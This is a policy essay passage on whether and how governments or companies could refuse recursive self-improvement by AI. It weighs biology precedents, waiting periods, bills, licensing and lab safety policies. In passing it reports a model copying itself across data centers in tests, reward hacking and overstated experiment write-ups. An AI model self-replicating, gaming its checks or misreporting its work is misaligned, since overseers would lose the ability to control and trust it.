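Requiring approval at every stage would be better, though approval can become a formality even when everyone follows the rules. If an engineer merges eight times as much code and spends the same time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check proposed changes as well. It calculated that Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. These reviews are useful, but they also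 mean that the person approving the AI's work increasingly relies on AI to judge it.

Only the autonomy rule separates the unattended run from everyday work. It depends on who made the main decisions, which is hard to establish from outside. A company could have its agents prepare two plans, ask an employee to pick one, and claim that a human made the decision. A reviewer might ask that employee to explain why the plan should work and what could go wrong, since it is harder to fake understanding than to sign off on a plan. But the reviewer would then be judging each project on its details, and outsiders could no longer easily check whether the company had followed the rule.

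The autonomy rule would also take effect late. A company could lawfully automate nearly all of its research while a few people still made the last few decisions. Under pressure from a competitor, it could then fully automate the research just by no longer consulting those people.

### A line through work already under way

The RAC had a much clearer line to draw than exists in AI research, because a scientist either set out to change reproductive cells or did not. Only a few unusual cases were hard to classify, such as gene transfer in the womb and mitochondrial replacement, whereas most of the research AI companies do is hard to classify.

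The RAC also acted early. In 1985 nobody could responsibly make a germline change in a patient, and no company depended on doing so. A broad refusal in AI would come after companies had reorganized their research around the practice. They would also struggle to give up the tool in-house while selling it, because customers pay for the same programming ability, and some of those customers build AI.

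Full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, looks somewhat like germline editing in 1985 because nobody can do it yet. A review body could refuse it now without stopping any existing project. Companies might welcome the refusal, since ruling out full self-improvement would let them defend AI-assisted programming separately, much as the RAC's drafters defended somatic treatment.

But the RAC's policy was in place for almost three decades before CRISPR made germline editing practical. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be possible soon. Companies are also approaching it through ordinary work, as each model takes over a few more tasks from people, so there may be no obvious first proposal to refuse.

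### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

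Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints the statement and counts 1,224 signatures by the following day. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. According to an estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers, almost 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, and 267 of the 1,134 people on it had signed anonymously.

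*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement does not ask anyone to stop or slow down now. The signatories asked the government because no lab can risk slowing down by itself, a problem that *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes.

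This wording attracted people who disagree about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee signed but said they did not favor stopping. Such broad agreement is politically useful, but the signatories reached it by leaving out everything a refusal would have to specify, including which work it covers and who may lift it.

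Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement too mild. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed that way about whether it would collapse. He also doubts that the security measures and oversight mentioned in the statement could contain AI that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, better tools for managing the pace will not be enough, and the only safe policy is not to start recursive self-improvement.

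Mowshowitz agrees that the statement understates the danger but defends it as a necessary first step, because governments cannot coordinate a slowdown at short notice if nobody has worked out how. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to start working together without waiting for the federal government, and said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

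### Anthropic's waiting period

In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown. The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It did not offer to pause alone, which it thought would mainly change who was in the lead. It also pointed out that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, a condition for ending it and somebody to settle disputes. A standing refusal needs much the same, except for the condition for ending it.

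In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. But he also thinks no company should carry out full recursive self-improvement, and he wants legislation to set speed limits that would prevent it.

The main limit Dario Amodei proposes is a waiting period, in a passage Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for roughly the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei offers this as a principled way to divide a spectrum that runs from AI-written code for filtering data to models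 that build their successors without anyone understanding how.

The waiting period avoids the faults of both the assistance rule and the approval rule. It depends on which model did the work and when, not on how closely people supervised it. An engineer could still merge training code written by an older model, but could not use the new model for the same job, even with a manager's approval. Inspectors could check compliance from records of what the new model did.

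The wait would only postpone the unattended run, not prevent it, so it would work as a short moratorium that restarts with each model. Companies might also try to avoid it by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and arguing that none was significantly more capable. The rule would therefore need a measure of capability that the companies did not choose.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, considers the plan far too weak. He is especially scathing about the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted. He calculates that if AI escaped human control after six more generations, six waits of 14 days would delay this by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about 12 to 18 months, which might be enough to learn something useful. Six generations is only a guess, and Häggström says it may be much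 too high.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic has done as a sign of the pressure to keep up with competitors. He has so far found little support for making everyone wait, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have been met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

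### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Two members of Congress want the government to measure how quickly companies are handing AI research over to AI before deciding whether to restrict the practice. In August 2026, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, presents the bill as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier". The sponsors argue that the government has no reliable way to track this shift, and that no federal agency was able to anticipate July's attack on Hugging Face.

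The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests some frontier models before release under agreements with their developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill, would let NIST sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to build the model. NIST could ask for any measure of this that the developer already kept, an estimate of how much of the work AI had done "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research by itself, but the bill would not prohibit any research.

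These disclosures would help a regulator choose a definition. Anthropic counts merged lines and Google counts rounds of instructions, so nobody can say which company has automated more of its research. The bill does not impose a common measure, but NIST could compare the companies' methods. NIST would also have to decide what counts as human review, since the approval rule shows that a review may involve very little.

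The bill would give the government little leverage over developers. A developer that did not want to disclose its figures could decline to sign, and the government would then lose its chance to test the model. NIH could withhold money that scientists needed, but NIST could withhold only an inspection that a company might not want. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill, H.R. 10180, as introduced, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

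In 1976, NIH prohibited first and gathered evidence afterward. Measuring first avoids banning something that officials cannot define, and it places very little burden on the companies. But the research continues in the meantime, and NIST may still be comparing methods if full recursive self-improvement arrives soon.

### The case against a halt

Some people think a halt is unnecessary because the loop will slow down on its own. The Huxiu essay gives three reasons. The first is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much you gain by speeding up the rest. If training runs and waiting for chips take up 40 percent of the time needed to build a model, doing everything else instantly would make the process only 2.5 times faster (1 ÷ 0.4).

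Anthropic accepts that the law applies and has seen it in its own backlog of code reviews. But a developer moving 2.5 times faster could still outpace regulators, and the slow part may speed up too. If AI finds ways to train models with less computing power, training runs will get shorter.

The essay also argues that research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. It cites work by the economist Charles Jones and others, who found that keeping computer chips improving steadily came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. This is good evidence that progress takes more and more research effort, but weaker evidence that it will slow, because the chip industry found the extra researchers and chips kept improving. An AI company could add researchers much faster by running more copies of its best model, as long as it could get the chips.

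Finally, AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in board games, mathematical proofs and code with automatic tests. Few important scientific questions can be checked this way. If developers use a substitute measure, the model may learn to exploit it, like the AI in a boat-racing game that circled to collect bonus points and never finished the race. The lack of reliable checks could well limit how far the loop goes, but that is not very reassuring, because a company might approve a successor that had become better mainly at passing its tests. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment were a mild version of the same problem.

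Others think a halt would do harm. The essay describes "effective accelerationists" in Silicon Valley who regard slowing down as a crime, because patients would die waiting for treatments that AI could have found. The strength of this objection depends on how long the halt lasts and what it covers. If the refusal covered only unattended research, scientists could still use AI to look for treatments, though they might have to wait longer for better models.

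The more common worry is that some developers would continue while others stopped. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to join a slowdown, and that a global pause is out of reach without China. These objections are strong against one company or country stopping alone, and weaker against a refusal that every leading developer observes. But Anthropic also notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

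*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes safeguards for companies that go ahead with recursive self-improvement. They would have to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerged from AI-accelerated research. If rapid, autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities became possible, they would also need security good enough to stop people and AI systems from stealing their most important software. Governments could require these safeguards without first agreeing on a definition of recursive self-improvement, and would still need them if a developer ignored a refusal they had announced.

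## Who could refuse an AI project, and what they could withhold

NIH's refusals influenced universities because universities needed its grants. Frontier developers do not need research grants, and public money for AI research is small next to what they spend. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $400 million network of remotely programmable laboratories and is paying $380 million of that. In February 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mostly on servers and data centers. That would be about $500 million a day, more than the NSF is putting into the whole network.

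In the 1970s NIH paid for much of the leading work on gene splicing. By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index attributes nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 to companies. The US government does help academics who work on AI, through a national pool of computing and data that has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. If officials withdrew that help to enforce a refusal, they would hurt university scientists, including some who study AI safety, while companies would continue their work.

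### What could take the place of grants

| What to withhold | Who controls it | Whom it reaches | How a breach might show | How developers could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few designers, chiefly Nvidia; the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC; governments that license exports | Anyone building a large data center | Sales records, electricity use, inspections | Use chips they already own, smuggle them or buy from China |
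| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller providers | Developers that rent computers | The provider's own usage records | Build their own data centers or rent abroad |
| Government contracts | The agency doing the buying | Companies that want the business | Contract reviews | Give up the business |
| A license to develop | A regulator, once a legislature creates one | Everyone in the country | Inspections, staff who report violations | Move abroad or modify a downloadable model in private |
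| A favorable audit | Outside auditors | Companies that must have one or agree to it | The auditor's access to records and staff | Pick a lenient auditor or narrow the task |
| Protection from lawsuits | Courts, legislatures and insurers | Companies with assets to lose | Usually an injury or an accident | Pay claims themselves or dispute the cause |

Chips are the closest match to grants, since every frontier developer needs them and few companies can supply them. The US Commerce Department already restricts exports of the most advanced ones, but those controls do not stop American companies from buying them for data centers at home. A new law could stop only future deliveries. Developers use the same chips to train a successor and to serve customers, so a government could not withhold them from one kind of research alone. It could withhold them as a penalty, much as NIH punished Martin Cline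 by withholding a grant that had not paid for his treatments abroad. Chip controls would do much less against self-replication. The Qwen model that copied itself from Canada to India in the Palisade tests needed only one data-center chip for each copy.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer quickly and knows roughly how much computing the customer uses. But it would be an odd choice of enforcer, since Amazon and Google both rent computers to Anthropic and have invested in it. A refusal that relied on cloud providers would also most affect the companies that rent, because Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, run their own data centers.

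Government contracts are worth less to AI developers than they appear to be. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each. Anthropic kept its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons even after the department moved to cut the company off over them in early 2026. In that case the department wanted fewer restrictions, so contracts may not even push developers toward safety.

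### Licensing, and a precedent in biology

A license is a form of binding approval, and the United States already licenses work with some dangerous germs and toxins. In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the Federal Select Agent Program as a model for AI. With some exemptions, anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed germ or toxin must register, regardless of who funds the work. The FBI checks applicants' backgrounds, and inspectors visit before registration and sometimes unannounced afterward. Laboratories must renew their registration every three years.

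The program also restricts particular experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to drugs, unless senior officials approve. By late 2021 it had prevented about ten such experiments. By 2016 it had suspended or revoked about ten laboratories' permission to use listed agents, at a time when about 300 were registered. Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the program has probably reduced risk, though part of their evidence comes from interviews with three former officials who had worked with it.

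The program's main weakness is that it relies on a list. Inspectors can check a freezer for anthrax, but the program does not cover a new germ engineered to be worse than anything listed. Canada handles this better by also requiring a license for research on engineered pathogens and making applicants assess the risks and plan how to control them. AI regulators would need a similar approach because nobody can list dangerous models before they exist. They would also need inspectors who understand the research, and governments have struggled to hire such people.

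The proposal that most resembles the RAC is older and more modest. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan 2019) suggested modeling AI review mainly on the biosafety committees that oversee recombinant DNA work at individual institutions, with closer scrutiny for riskier projects. There were 1,362 of these committees in September 2019. Similar boards review research on people, and a scientist who skips that review may face a misconduct charge or have a journal retract the work. Academics fear these penalties, but a company that does not plan to publish has little reason to, so a committee of this kind would need the backing of licensing or some other legal power.

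Liability is slower than a license, since courts usually act after someone has been hurt. It could still work beforehand if the law required insurance. American nuclear plants must carry it, and an AI law could require it for training frontier models. An insurer that declined to cover unattended successor training would then be refusing a class of work. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have none on record from an AI system escaping control. A large enough disaster would also exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

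### Did Anthropic withdraw a promise to pause?

Until a government creates a license, companies decide for themselves which work to refuse. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

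Some people dispute how firm the promise was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote of the published policy. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

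Many people read it differently, and Anthropic's staff seem to have encouraged them to. In an exchange under the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company's future decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause unilaterally. So Anthropic did withdraw a promise, though one it had already weakened. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now think the labs' safety commitments are worthless.

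Anthropic's reason was competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund give a second reason that applies to any refusal a company enforces against itself. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means an expensive pause, the company has an incentive not to admit it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Although they worried at first about losing the commitment to pause, they came to prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow.

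The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 still commits the company to delaying development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

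The definition of "highly capable" shows how hard it is to set a threshold for recursive self-improvement. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic clarified that a constant rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company may be near the threshold on one measure. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, the policy calls for detailed logs, stronger security research and an outside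 review of its risk report, but does not require Anthropic to stop.

Other companies have made similar promises. A September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes Meta as saying in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI as saying that it would "halt further development", if their systems outran their safeguards. Sanders's office, which was promoting a ban, complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep their word. No law obliges a company to keep such a promise in its original form.

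### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act contains the closest thing in AI law to a standing categorical refusal. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices outright, including social scoring and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. A company can't apply for permission by arguing that its social scoring system is fair. But the bans mostly cover how people use AI, and they don't include self-replication or recursive self-improvement. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

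The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale or have it recalled, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. In effect, it can withhold access to the European market, which companies value far more than a research grant. That threat would not deter a company that kept its best model in-house to help build the next one, since it would have nothing on sale in Europe to lose.

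A voluntary code of practice covers more of the development process. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable. But they set their own standard of acceptability, and Meta declined to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state and to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that wrote a refusal into its framework would be legally bound by it, at least until it published a revision. Companies can limit this by keeping some commitments in a separate document. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so what it promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable in California.

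New York came closer to giving a state the power to refuse. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and they removed that ban. Even the stronger version covered only release, so it would not have stopped a developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

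### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page safety accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

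The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). At a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31 and to aim for a first board review by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

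Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. An auditor checks a company against a standard, so if the standard allows agents to train their successor unattended, a good auditor can confirm only that the company is monitoring them properly. The accord doesn't require the January standards to include a refusal, but they could, and auditors could then check whether the companies were observing it.

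Developers also give the government early access to their models voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order in June asked developers for access up to 30 days before release. aicentral's *Free to Build* reports that the White House shelved an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. The framework for these reviews was still secret in September, when AI policy advocates sent the president a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asking him to publish it. NIH, by contrast, publishes proposals for its riskiest microbe experiments and invites comments before deciding.

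Export law may give the government a stronger power. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu, a California Democrat, as saying that the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. If so, the government can already limit who uses a finished model without asking Congress. It would need a different power to decide whether a company may build the model.

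### A ban, an off switch and a bar on state laws

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The law would apply regardless of who funded the work.

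The summary's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That sounds more like what AI companies call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released a model that its president said might already qualify as AGI. A court that accepted both the definition and the president's statement might have to order the destruction of a product on sale. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what the sponsors fear but much harder to test. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, so they may have tightened the definition since.

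Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, which is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay. The bill would let the government stop a system that was copying itself, if it was still running on the company's machines, but would not stop anyone from building such a system.

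Another proposal would limit what states can refuse. In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and a federal AI testing center would get $100 million a year.

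Recursive self-improvement is a way of developing models, so the draft would forbid a state from refusing to allow it. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable case, since a developer could move its research out of a state that refused it. But the draft would remove states' power to refuse without giving that power to any federal body. In July, House members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

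### If rivals keep going

If the United States refused a class of AI work, Chinese companies could continue it. Anthropic makes the same argument about companies, and adds that a developer that paused alone would lose its chance to do useful safety research. The problem is worse between countries because no regulator has authority over both. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) describes China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI.

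How much a country or company would lose by refusing depends on what it refuses. Suppose a country is nine months ahead of rivals that are progressing at the same pace. If a refusal slowed the country by a fifth and its rivals kept their pace, its lead would last almost four years. If the country kept its pace but its rivals took up the refused work and doubled their speed, they would catch up in nine months. Competition is therefore a much stronger objection to refusing recursive self-improvement, whose purpose is speed, than to refusing self-replication. A company gains little from a product that copies itself without permission, and its customers would probably object.

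Supporters of a refusal answer that countries could check on one another. Large data centers use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and inspectors could compare the number of chips with records of how they were used. These checks would work better for big training runs than for the small experiments that lead up to them, which look like ordinary research and could run on a small share of a company's computers. An agreement might therefore have to govern when companies train large models and how they use those models, as a waiting period would, and leave most of the research unrestricted.

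The other reply is that few developers would have to agree. Six companies signed the White House accord. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for the frontier labs to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties can verify. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards could fit such an agreement, since it takes effect once the others can show they are being careful. Companies that agree to slow down together might face antitrust claims, so they would probably want the government's permission. They would also need Chinese developers to join, and some of those publish their models for anyone to download and modify.

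### How far the biology cases transfer

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. Scientists observed the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing because they were a small community with shared norms and were debating a narrow technical question of safety. Agreement was harder to reach on germline editing, which raised ethical questions and involved more people and more money. For AI, Vermeer cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause, which many of its own signatories ignored.

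Since then more people in the industry have accepted that there is a serious risk, as the 1,200 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show. Vermeer also allowed that an incident might change things if it made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest so far to such an incident. Within three months it had helped prompt several bills and a voluntary accord, but no government had refused any kind of AI research.

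A second difference is that genetic engineers work with physical things, such as cell cultures and patients, and strict laws already governed much of that work. Congress could block edited embryos with a short rider because companies already needed the FDA's permission for a trial. AI developers need no such permission, so Congress would first have to require it.

The comparison is less convincing where Vermeer counts private companies' lead in development as a similarity between the two fields. The similarity holds for the startups now trying to edit embryos, but in the 1970s many of the leading gene splicers were university scientists with NIH grants. The moratorium and the rules that followed, the most successful of the biology cases, depended on scientists whose employers NIH could punish.

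The RAND study's other cases may fit AI better. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling physical things, such as enriched uranium and missiles, because they could not reliably keep the knowledge secret. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips, so a refusal to allow certain training runs could rely on similar controls. Self-replication by a small downloadable model is more like strong encryption software, whose export the United States restricted for two decades. Determined foreigners got it anyway, and American companies lost sales. The weakened versions made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023, including in radio systems used by public safety organizations. Vermeer warns that if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers, controlling the hardware may not work either.

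Genetic engineering offers one encouraging precedent for agreement between rivals. Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference in 1975 and joined the consensus on how to resume the research safely. But the laboratory precautions required little of their country, and nobody had the right to inspect Soviet laboratories. At the time, the Soviet government was expanding a secret biological weapons program, which later used genetic engineering.
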